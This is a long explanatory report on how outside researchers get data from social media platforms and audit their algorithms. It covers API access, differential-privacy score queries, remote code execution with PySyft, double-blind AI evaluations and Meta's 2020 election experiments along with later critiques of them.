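Journalists and academics long relied on CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook bought in 2016 that tracked how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Kevin Roose of the New York Times used it to publish daily lists of the links that drew the most reactions, comments and shares. Conservative commentators often dominated these lists. Facebook objected that the counts did not show how many people had seen a post. The objection was fair, but users could not check it because CrowdTangle did not give them view counts.

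Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. The Content Library that replaced it includes view counts, which makes it better for some research. But Bruns notes that journalists can't get access, so Roose could not use it to make his lists.

Twitter had been more generous than Facebook. From 2021, approved academics could collect up to ten million posts a month for free. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) recounts that Twitter, under Musk, withdrew free academic access in 2023. Wired reported that the cheapest of the new packages for large users cost $42,000 a month. Projects that tracked a topic from year to year had to pay for access or stop.

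A platform can also punish researchers for collecting data without it, as Facebook did with New York University's Ad Observatory. The project belonged to Cybersecurity for Democracy, the group that later documented TikTok's server errors. Thousands of volunteers installed the project's browser extension, which copied the political ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's stated reasons for showing those ads. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. This cut off their access to CrowdTangle and to Facebook's own ad archive, which they were using for other work.

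Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to act. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found no threat to privacy. A senior official at the commission then wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not stop it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

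A team with an API account therefore risks losing it by using other methods. Yet every test that found videos missing from TikTok's API also relied on checking the site or app. Boutopoulou, who led a UK study of data access, argues that researchers need several routes to data at once, including scraping, data donated by users and an independent body that would hold platform data.

### The platforms' reasons for restricting access

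Privacy is the platforms' strongest argument. In 2018 Facebook admitted that a Cambridge academic's quiz app had gathered data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the app, and that the data had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The app used an interface that Facebook supplied. A clean room would have made that transfer much harder. Bruns and Vodden (2026) trace the design to worries that researchers would store or share data beyond the agreed terms.

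The duty to delete also protects users. Someone who takes down an embarrassing video has good reason to want it gone from university computers too. But deletion removes the evidence of what a platform recommended before its moderators stepped in. Platforms could reduce this conflict by keeping anonymous totals for removed posts, such as the number on each topic and how often users saw them.

A follower threshold similarly keeps people with a small audience out of research databases. It works poorly on a platform whose algorithm can show an unknown person's post to a million strangers. Bekavac and Mayer encountered this problem when their Instagram account kept receiving posts from small accounts.

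Platforms also have grounds to resist scraping, which can overload their servers and feed commercial databases. Clearview AI, for example, built a facial recognition service from billions of photographs it scraped from the web. But a ban on scraping restrains academics, who need their universities' approval, more than it restrains firms like Clearview. Bekavac and Mayer observe that commercial scrapers routinely collect more than vetted researchers are allowed to. They suggest letting approved researchers use registered accounts or known internet addresses to scrape public pages, so that platforms can identify them.

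Other restrictions have little to do with privacy or security. For example, TikTok's API withheld a public video by the company's chief executive, and Meta can end a project without giving a reason.

### Compared with an internal audit

A university team with API access could not repeat Twitter's amplification study on Facebook. It could count the views of politicians' posts, but it would have no comparison group of users with chronological feeds and could not tell how many different people each party had reached. Meta's staff could get both from their own systems. They could also trace an unexpected figure back to the table it came from, while the university team would have to file a support request.

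The university team is freer to choose its question and to publish. Meta approves the general purpose of the research, but it doesn't see the manuscript and can't suppress an embarrassing result. Other approved researchers can run the same queries, though they may get fewer posts if users or moderators have since deleted some. Giglietto did not need Meta's consent to publish his finding about Italian politicians, whereas Twitter's finding about conservative politicians came out because the company's own staff chose to publish it.

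## Letting auditors query the ranking algorithm under privacy protection

Research APIs omit the score that a platform's model gives a post for each user, which is the number an auditor of ranking most wants. This model, called a relevance estimator, predicts how likely a user is to respond to a post or an advertisement. The platform uses the prediction to decide what to show and in what order.

Imana and colleagues proposed that platforms let approved auditors request the ranking algorithm's scores, with enough random noise added to hide any one person's data. In 2023 the non-profit OpenMined tried another arrangement with LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion, in which outsiders wrote analysis code that ran on company data they never saw.

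### What a relevance score decides

X's published code shows how a feed uses such scores. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X*, X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts when a user opens the main feed. For each post, a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of response, such as a like, a reply or a repost. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

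Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. X then adjusts the score. Under the code's default settings, a reply posted by an account the user doesn't follow keeps only 56% of its score.

X has not released the model or the weights it actually uses. Every weight in the public code is zero, so running the published formula gives every post a score of zero.

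Ads compete in an auction that adjusts each bid by the ad's predicted relevance to the user. In a simplified version, one employer bids $2 per click and a model predicts a 1% chance that a particular user will click, so showing the ad is worth 2 cents. A rival bids $1, but the model predicts a 3% chance of a click, so its ad is worth 3 cents and wins. If the model predicts that men are more likely to click on a job ad, the ad can therefore be shown to more men even if the employer never mentioned gender.

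### Why outcomes alone are hard to interpret

An engineering ad can reach more men than women because of competing advertisers' bids or differences in men's and women's log-on habits, rather than the platform's algorithm. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) adds two other possible causes. The employer may have chosen targeting options that favour men. It may also have asked the platform to maximise clicks rather than reach, and men may click on such ads more.

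Even if the algorithm is responsible for the disparity, the platform could argue that more of the men in the audience were qualified, and US law may excuse a disparity that results from differences in qualifications.

The 2021 study avoided these problems by running pairs of ads at the same time. One pair advertised delivery driver jobs at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, a grocery service whose drivers are mostly women. The jobs need similar qualifications, so an algorithm that considered only qualifications should have shown both ads to a similar mix of people. The researchers found a gender difference between the ads' audiences on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, but no such difference on LinkedIn.

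This method depends on finding two employers with similar jobs whose workforces skew in opposite directions, so it doesn't transfer easily to housing ads or to race. If auditors had the scores, rival bids and log-on habits wouldn't matter, because the platform can score an ad for a user even when the user is offline and nobody else is bidding.

### The audit in four steps

In the proposed audit, the auditor first chooses an ad and an audience. For the engineering job, the auditor might recruit 2,000 men and 2,000 women, all qualified engineers, and upload the ad with a separate list of accounts for each group. Platforms already let advertisers upload customer lists, so part of the necessary software exists. Volunteers can consent and state their qualifications, but they may differ from ordinary users. The platform could supply a random sample instead, but the auditor would then depend on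 the platform for both the audience and the scores.

The platform then runs its production model on every account. It holds temporary factors constant, such as the time of day and how long someone has been logged in, so that any difference comes from what the platform has learned about the users.

In the third step, the platform counts how many people on each list received each score, adds noise to the counts and returns them. Finally, the auditor compares the two distributions using a fairness measure of their choice.

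The auditor never sees anyone's individual score, the model, its code or its training data. The platform doesn't need to know anyone's gender or race, so it doesn't have to collect that sensitive information. In practice, the platform could often guess from the names how the two lists differ, and an engineering ad sent with a list of men and a list of women makes the auditor's question fairly obvious.

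### Differential privacy and the noise

A relevance score can expose private facts. If the model gives an ad for disability insurance a high relevance score for Anna, she may be disabled or caring for someone who is. Returning only totals would not fully protect her, because an auditor could request the totals for a list that includes Anna, request them again without her, and subtract to get her score.

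Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn this way. Take two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that are identical except that one includes Anna. A procedure M that adds random noise is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D₁ and D₂ exchanged. Whatever result the auditor sees would thus have been almost as likely without Anna. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how close "almost" is. At ε = 0.1, including Anna can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000 times, which is a very weak promise.

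Imana and colleagues use a standard method, the Laplace mechanism. The platform adds a random number to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1/ε. This is enough because Anna has only one score, so she can change only one count, by one. About 95% of the time, the noise falls within three people of zero at ε = 1 and within thirty at ε = 0.1.

Each further query about the same people reveals a little more, so the platform has to set a total budget for ε. In the simplest accounting the values add up, so two queries at 0.5 use a budget of 1. With that budget, an auditor testing fifty job ads on the same volunteers would have only 0.02 for each, and the noise in each count could easily exceed a hundred people. Imana and colleagues leave open how to divide the budget and how often to renew it. These choices could restrict auditors more than the noise in any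 single query.

### A job advertisement with numbers

For job ads, the paper measures fairness by equality of opportunity, which requires qualified people to have the same chance of receiving each score regardless of their group.

P(a, y) = share of the qualified people in group a who receive score y

fairness gap = largest difference in P(a, y) between any two groups, at any score

The auditor chooses a tolerance, α, and treats the algorithm as fair if the gap is at most α. In this invented example, the platform sorts scores into three bands and uses ε = 1. The auditor sees only the columns marked "returned".

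| Score | Men, true count | Men, returned | Women, true count | Women, returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 501 | 850 | 849 |
| Medium | 600 | 598 | 750 | 753 |
| High | 900 | 902 | 400 | 399 |

About 45% of the men and 20% of the women received a high score, with 2,000 people in each group. The gap is 25 percentage points, so the algorithm fails a test that allows a gap of up to 20 points. The noise added to protect privacy barely affected the answer.

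The measure can miss large disparities when there are many possible scores. Suppose women's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 50 and men's from 51 to 100. Every man outscores every woman, but each score is held by 2% of one group and none of the other, so the measured gap is only 2 percentage points and the algorithm passes easily. For continuous scores, the paper suggests comparing the share of each group above a given score. In this example, that would show a gap of 100 percentage points at a score of 50, so an auditor should also use this comparison when there are a hundred possible scores.

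The paper calls a 20-point tolerance comparable to the "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. But that rule compares ratios, so a result can be within the tolerance and still fail the rule. If 20% of men and 5% of women received a high score, the difference would be only 15 points, but the women's rate would be a quarter of the men's.

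### How many more people the noise requires

Noise makes the comparison less precise, and the auditor can compensate by recruiting more people. Let |A| be the number of groups, |Y| the number of possible scores, and δ the accepted chance of error. The paper derives the number of qualified people that each group must contain:

without privacy: n ≥ (2/α²) × ln(2|A||Y|/δ)

with privacy: n ≥ (8/α²) × ln(3|A||Y|/δ)

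For two groups, 100 scores, a tolerance of 0.2 and 95% confidence, the auditor needs 450 people per group without privacy protection and 1,879 with it, about 4.2 times as many.

Most of the increase arises because the proof reserves half of the auditor's allowed error for the noise. This halves the allowed sampling error, which requires four times as many people because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The logarithms raise the ratio further, to 4 × ln 3/ln 2 (6.34) in the extreme case, but it stays close to 4 for realistic choices.

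Four times as many people is guaranteed to be enough for any ε above α/2, but it can be more than the noise requires. At ε = 1, an error of three people in a group of 1,879 is less than 0.2 percentage points, so reserving half the permitted error for noise is generous. An auditor who reserved less would need fewer people.

The required sample size depends much more on the tolerance than on the privacy protection. To detect a gap of 5 points instead of 20, the same formulas require about 7,200 people per group without privacy and 30,100 with it. Earlier audits of platforms used several thousand people, so a volunteer panel could detect large score gaps but would probably miss small ones. The guarantee also requires ε to exceed α/2, which limits how often the auditor can query the panel. With a total budget of 1 and a tolerance of 0.2, the guarantee covers at most nine queries.

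### From scores to what people see

Suppose the engineering ad receives equal scores for men and women, but other advertisers pay more to reach women. Men will still see the ad more often. An auditor who checked only the scores would correctly find no bias in the relevance estimator, but qualified women would still miss the job. To measure who gets the opportunity, an auditor needs delivery figures as well as scores.

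After its model scores posts, X multiplies the scores by adjustment factors, can remove posts that its language model Grok has labelled as spam or violent, and then mixes in advertisements and other items. An auditor would have to agree with the platform on which number to return, since equal predictions could still lead to unequal feeds.

Fairness is also harder to define for political content. The algorithm will probably score Orange Party posts higher for Orange supporters than for Blue supporters, because Orange supporters have clicked on more of them. Auditors can use job qualifications to decide which users the algorithm should treat alike, but politics has no obvious equivalent.

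Imana and colleagues presented a design and a proof but did not build a working system, and they wrote that full implementation would need a platform's collaboration. The auditor would also have to trust the answers the platform computed. Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads brought in an outside reviewer, but the reviewer's role was to check Meta's compliance with the settlement.

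In November 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X* still listed model scores among the things researchers would have to request. X's 2023 code openly multiplied the scores of paying "verified" authors by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run, but verification is still an input to the unreleased model. An auditor could test whether it raises a post's score by having the model score matched posts with verification status switched on and off, a query of the kind Imana and colleagues proposed.

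Other researchers have proposed variations. In *P2NIA* (2025), the platform releases a single artificial dataset, produced under differential privacy, and the auditor tests it without making further requests. The auditor can't run out of privacy budget halfway through an audit, but also can't follow up a surprising result by trying a different ad. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) proposes an interface that provides totals, such as a post's reach in different demographic groups, with ε between 1 and 10. The upper end of that range would give users very little formal protection. The paper estimates that a major platform would need six to twelve months to build the interface, and argues that the main barrier is institutional rather than technical.

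### Running outsiders' code on company data

A score query has a fixed form, in which the auditor supplies content and people and gets back counts. In remote execution, the auditor writes a program, the company runs it on data that stays on its server, and the auditor receives only the result. This lets the auditor ask questions that the designers of an interface did not anticipate.

OpenMined's free software for this is called PySyft. Its trials on platforms grew out of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies formed after a terrorist live-streamed his attack on two New Zealand mosques in 2019. The alliance wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms were leading people to extremist content. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the Dailymotion trial worked.

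Dailymotion created a dataset that linked each video's title and tags to a measure of how heavily the algorithm had recommended it, and loaded it onto a secure server. The company gave the researchers mock data to develop their code with. The researchers proposed to study whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation of the method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run. The researchers concluded that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

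LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows of data, according to OpenDP, whose software added the noise. Each row recorded the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. LinkedIn's data managers set the privacy budget. The researchers studied, among other things, how the algorithm distributed job postings across industries.

OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn spread content more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations. This comparison is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves, because videos and professional posts may differ in how widely they appeal, and a few videos might dominate a site under any ranking. LinkedIn's data could not resolve this either, since it left out the posts that ranked lower or lost.

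These trials show that outsiders can get useful answers from private records without receiving a copy of them. Four researchers took part, and the first phase ended in November 2023. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a profile that OpenMined supplied to a British government website, goes further, saying the approach enables "truly independent third party audits at scale".

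Beers and Toner give reason to doubt this, since the company could approve or refuse every research question in the deployments they reviewed. The public would learn that Dailymotion's algorithm did not favour suggestive videos, but might never hear of a question a company had refused. Beers and Toner therefore want the law to be able to compel companies to accept important projects.

Reviewing the code takes staff time and lets the company see in advance what the auditor suspects. OpenMined says PySyft can also approve some requests automatically if they satisfy privacy rules. This would speed up the work and give the company less chance to reject an awkward question, although the company would still set the rules and choose which data to load.

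Remote execution on platforms has spread slowly. OpenMined announced a partnership with Twitter's ethics team, inspired by the amplification study, but Musk's company then dismissed the team. OpenMined also began a trial programme with Reddit to give researchers bulk access to data. In 2025 the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* still described a global research network as something the participants would like to build in future phases.

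### Hiding the test from the company

By 2026 the most advanced use of PySyft was testing language models rather than feeds. Outside evaluators of a language model have their own secret to protect, the test questions, which may end up in the training data and inflate later scores if the developer sees them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for the evaluator, it is also harder to trust that the evaluation is independent.

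A secure enclave can protect both the developer and the evaluator. It is a computer whose processor encrypts everything in memory with keys the machine's owner can't read. It also issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both parties check the fingerprint, upload their material in encrypted form, and approve the code before it runs. Either party may hide part of its code if the software confirms that the hidden part uses only functions that can't send data out.

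In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried out this kind of private testing with GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, though Anthropic could still read the evaluation code. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a commercial model in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the weights of Google's Gemini model and Google could not see the questions. One evaluator, the non-profit auditing institute AVERI, used unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test.

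The protection was incomplete. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of Google's code relied on proprietary components that the evaluators could neither inspect nor restrict to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's cloud service also hosted the enclave and verified its fingerprint, so the evaluators depended partly on the company they were hiding their questions from. The team found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing power did.

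The same technique could in principle hide an auditor's test posts from a social network, but a feed's ranking system would be harder to load into an enclave. The Gemini test used a small model and one graphics processor, while X's ranking draws on dozens of services and a constantly changing store of user data.

### Compared with an internal audit

A company's own analysts could run the engineering ad through the model without noise or a budget. If women received lower scores, the analysts could retrain the model without click histories and see whether the gap closed. They could also follow the ad through the auction to find out who saw it. An outsider with score queries could change the ad's photograph and keep the text, which might reveal what affected the scores, but each attempt would use up some of the budget.

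Outside auditors who query scores choose the ad, the groups and the definition of fairness, so they can test for harms that the company's staff never considered or preferred to ignore. Remote execution lets them analyze the data even more freely, but in the trials so far the company has had to agree to the research question.

*Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, an OECD report written by experts for the Global Partnership on AI, concludes that the best methods for studying how recommendations affect users are those that companies use internally. A score query can't replace an experiment like Twitter's, because it measures the model's predictions without changing anyone's feed. Auditors could use remote execution to analyse such an experiment if the company loaded the records, but LinkedIn's data covered only what its existing algorithm had shown people.

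## Studies designed by outside researchers and run by the platform

Platforms routinely experiment on their own feeds. In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to run such experiments for a group of outside academics, who wanted to know whether Facebook and Instagram made Americans more hostile to the opposing party, worse informed or less likely to vote.

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study is the main example of a platform running experiments designed by outside researchers. Most of it was research rather than auditing, because the academics measured the feed's effects without judging Meta against a stated standard. But an auditor testing a company's promises about its feed would need much the same arrangement and would face the same problems.

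### The rules of the 2020 election study

When Facebook (2020) announced the project that August, it made a list of promises. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the resulting papers, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, explains in its appendix how the promises worked in practice.

The academics came from Social Science One, the partnership through which Facebook had released its data on links. Its founders, Gary King and Nate Persily, recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then picked 15 colleagues, and Meta could not veto their choices. A sceptic could argue that Meta was already comfortable with people from Social Science One, although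 some of them had criticised the company for years.

Meta paid the participants and covered the cost of recruitment and surveys. The academics took no money from Meta, even for research assistants or time off teaching.

From March 2020 the academics proposed questions, and Meta's researchers told them which designs were feasible. Each paper's "core authors", all outside academics, had the final say over its plan and text if the team disagreed. The team also pre-registered its plans, filing its hypotheses and methods with an outside registry before it had the data. The plans stayed sealed during the study, but once they were public, readers could check whether the team had quietly dropped an awkward result.

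NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned the participants and matched them to voting records. Meta collected the data from its platforms, and the academics never held the raw records. Meta's staff wrote the code that turned those records into usable tables, and they ran most of the first analyses. The academics reviewed the code, looked at results over shared screens and, where possible, repeated the analyses on anonymised data inside Meta's secure workspace.

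Meta could refuse a proposed study on legal, privacy or practical grounds. It could not reject a finished paper because of its findings, but it could ask the academics to remove personal or confidential information. It asked for no changes to the paper on advertising.

But Meta had some control over what went into the papers even before that review. Allcott and colleagues had planned to report how many minutes a day people spent on Facebook and Instagram. Meta regards this as sensitive business information, so it supplied only figures relative to the average. This did little harm to a paper about advertising, but it would seriously hinder an audit of whether an app is addictive.

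The privacy rules also made mistakes harder to fix. A processing error attached the wrong advertising data to the Instagram participants. By the time the team noticed the error, it had cut the links between participants and their accounts, and it could recover the correct data for only 13% of the participants. The main results did not depend on these data.

The team also took precautions against influencing the election. It would have stopped any experiment that cut people's intention to vote by significantly more than five percentage points. It calculated that, even under its most pessimistic assumptions, the experiments could shift at most 49 votes between candidates in the largest state.

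### What the experiments changed and found

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that about 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation at the top of their feeds and that 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, agreed to take part. The team then randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of several altered versions of the platform. Three of the four papers published in July 2023 report experiments that lasted three months.

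Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Despite these changes, the researchers found no significant difference in polarization or political knowledge.

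In the second experiment, Facebook removed every post that a friend, group or page had reshared from participants' feeds. Participants saw less political news and less material from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about recent events, at least within the sample, probably because they had been getting news from reshared posts. The researchers again found no significant change in polarization.

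For the third study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) had Facebook demote posts from friends, groups and pages that shared a participant's politics. The experiment covered 23,377 people from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, or 143 and 92 posts on a typical day.

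Much of the space went to sources with no clear leaning, and the share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. Participants saw fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. But when they saw a like-minded post, they were more likely to click on it, like it or comment. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

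For the fourth paper, the researchers observed activity on Facebook without changing anyone's feed. The data covered 208 million American adults and about 640,000 links to political news shared between September 2020 and February 2021. For each link, the researchers compared three groups: the people whose friends, pages or groups had posted it, the people who saw it, and the people who clicked or otherwise reacted. The separation between liberals and conservatives increased from each group to the next. Far more links had an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one, and conservatives made up most of the audience for misinformation.

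This kind of census is arguably the project's most valuable product for an auditor. No outsider could have counted the people who might have seen a post but didn't, and research APIs leave out that comparison. But the gap between the first two groups reflects both the algorithm's choices and users' absence, because someone who didn't log in that day couldn't have seen the post under any ranking.

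*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024), a later paper from the project, reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers had some of them deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. People who deactivated took less part in politics, mainly online. Those who left Facebook knew less general news, but may also have believed less misinformation. Their self-reported votes were also somewhat less favorable to Donald Trump, though this result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

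For six weeks, the advertising experiment removed political ads from the feeds of some of its 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or views of the candidates. It appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2026, more than five years after the election. Other papers from the project cover the spread of misinformation, deceptive networks of accounts and the effect of deactivating an account on people's moods.

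### What three months without an effect can show

Nyhan and colleagues' experiment was large enough that its null result, meaning that they detected no effect, can't be blamed on a sample too small to reveal one. They could rule out even modest effects, of 0.12 standard deviations or more, where the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. For example, if people rate the other party from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move the average rating by 3 points.

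Showing Facebook users fewer like-minded posts in the last months of 2020 did not make them noticeably less polarized, and neither did a chronological feed or a ban on reshares. This is good evidence against these changes as a quick fix. Anyone who proposes them needs to explain why they would work better at another time or over a longer period.

The experiments provide much weaker evidence about whether Facebook had polarized people in the first place. Someone who joined in 2008 had been using it for twelve years before the team changed anything, and opinions formed over that time may not fade in three months.

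Everyone outside the experiment stayed on the ordinary feed. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians have a reason to write them, and people with chronological feeds see those posts too. Moving a few thousand people to a new feed leaves that incentive in place, whereas moving all 231 million American users might change what politicians write. No experiment of this design can measure that effect, however many people take part.

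The timing also mattered, because a bitter presidential campaign is a bad time to look for a drop in hostility between parties. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because increasing it might have harmed participants, but an increase could have a larger effect than a cut of the same size.

The participants also differed from typical users, with those in the Facebook control group spending 73% more time on the platform than the average American user. The researchers weighted the answers to resemble the wider population, but weighting can correct only for measured traits. The 1.3% who accepted the invitation may have been unusually interested in politics or unusually settled in their views.

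### Independence by permission

Meta invited Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin, to watch the project and report on it publicly. He was neither a paid employee of Meta nor a member of the academic team. Over three years he observed about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read drafts, emails and journal reviews.

Wagner wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview published a week after the first papers.

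The academics could choose only among experiments that Meta was willing to run. Some wanted to add new feed features that might reduce polarization or help people recognise falsehoods, but Meta refused to let them design anything that would change how Facebook worked. They could test what happened when Facebook removed something, but had little chance to find out whether a better feed was possible.

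The academics also didn't always know what to ask for. One team wanted data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, an academic expressed regret about the omission, and a Meta researcher replied that the team could have had network data. The researcher meant a different kind of network data, which another team was using. Wagner thought this might have been a simple misunderstanding, but former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

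He saw no such reticence about methods. Meta's researchers freely offered suggestions, argued with the academics and accepted their decisions. His concern was access to data, because outsiders can't object that a table is missing if they don't know it exists.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The first headlines suggested that Facebook might not have ruined politics. The academics agreed to the order, and there was an innocent reason for it, since the experiments were easier to analyse and leading journals like clear evidence of cause and effect. Whatever the motive, the order did not make any paper less accurate, but it determined which findings the public heard first.

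Wagner also had doubts about the rule against paying academics, which the academics had adopted to protect their reputation. These academics could hire assistants and even their own publicity firm with university money. Researchers at poorer institutions, especially outside the United States, could not work for years on those terms.

The publicity caused open disagreement. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". According to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner objected that no serious researcher blames social media alone, and *Science* also disputed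 Clegg's interpretation. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker protested.

Wagner's evidence supports both parts of his verdict. The academics had the final say over the text, and they used it. But "full" independence is too strong a description of a project in which Meta held the raw data and could turn down a study design.

### The emergency changes to the feed

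Another research group, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had altered the ranked feed while the project was measuring it. They counted 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the 2020 election, which Meta had designed to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had used the ranked feed as their control condition, and their paper did not report the changes.

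Bagchi and colleagues examined a separate set of Facebook data on views of news articles. From election day, 3 November 2020, until early March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of this gap. A reader unaware of those changes could think that Facebook's normal algorithm protected people from misinformation much better than it did.

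The ranked feed had 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. By a rough calculation, if the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them. The ranked feed would still have had fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%.

This calculation assumes that the changes were in force for the whole experiment, but only 51 of its 91 days fell on or after election day, which would make the correction smaller. But false claims about the election probably surged in November, so the 24% figure may understate how much misinformation the changes suppressed. The two studies also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources that Meta had repeatedly marked for misinformation.

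Guess and colleagues can partly defend their findings because they assigned people to the two feeds at random, so they measured real differences between a chronological feed and Facebook's ranked feed as it operated in those months. They also warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. But that general warning was inadequate because it didn't tell readers that the ranking system had changed. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors of *Science* wrote that the emergency measures might have influenced the paper's conclusions.

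The implications for polarization are less clear. If the normal algorithm makes people more polarized, comparing a chronological feed with a temporarily calmer one would understate the harm. The survey dates allow a possible check. NORC surveyed participants between 4 and 18 November and again in December, and those who answered in early November had spent most of the experiment on the feed as it was before the election. If users of the two feeds were equally polarized even then, the emergency changes would be a weak explanation for the null result.

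*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of industry control over such research, also complains that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the changes. It argues more broadly that academics who rely on a platform's own classifications produce findings that others can't replicate. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, used an internal Facebook model to classify people as liberal or conservative. They checked its output against participants' own descriptions of their politics, but an outsider repeating the experiment on another platform would have to build a new model.

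Pre-registration did not prevent the problem, because it bound the academics to their plan without requiring Meta to record what it did to the feed. Bagchi and colleagues note that the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. They warn that a company which knows it is under study could alter its algorithm to improve its image. Nobody has shown that Meta changed the feed for that reason in 2020, when it also had an obvious reason to act against false claims of fraud. A dated log of major ranking changes, given to the academics as the experiment ran, would have let them compare results before and after each change.

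The critique itself depended on Meta's cooperation. Its figures come from link data that Facebook supplied to academics and has not updated since 2022. Giglietto once found a serious error in the same dataset.

### Experiments without the platform's consent

Researchers can change what people see without asking the platform, for example with a browser extension that rearranges the feed on a volunteer's own computer. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, researchers used such an extension to move posts expressing hostility to the opposing party or to democratic norms up or down in X users' feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this affected how people felt about the opposing party.

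The extension let those researchers design their own feed, which the academics working with Meta had wanted to do and could not. But it can only rearrange or hide the posts that X sends to the browser, and it doesn't show how X chose them. It is also hard to use on phones, where people do much of their scrolling in an app.

Gauthier and colleagues used a simpler method in the 2023 experiment on X mentioned earlier. They paid people to stay on whichever of X's two existing feeds they had been assigned. The experiment had 4,965 participants and ran for seven weeks, making it about a fifth the size of Nyhan and colleagues' experiment and about half as long.

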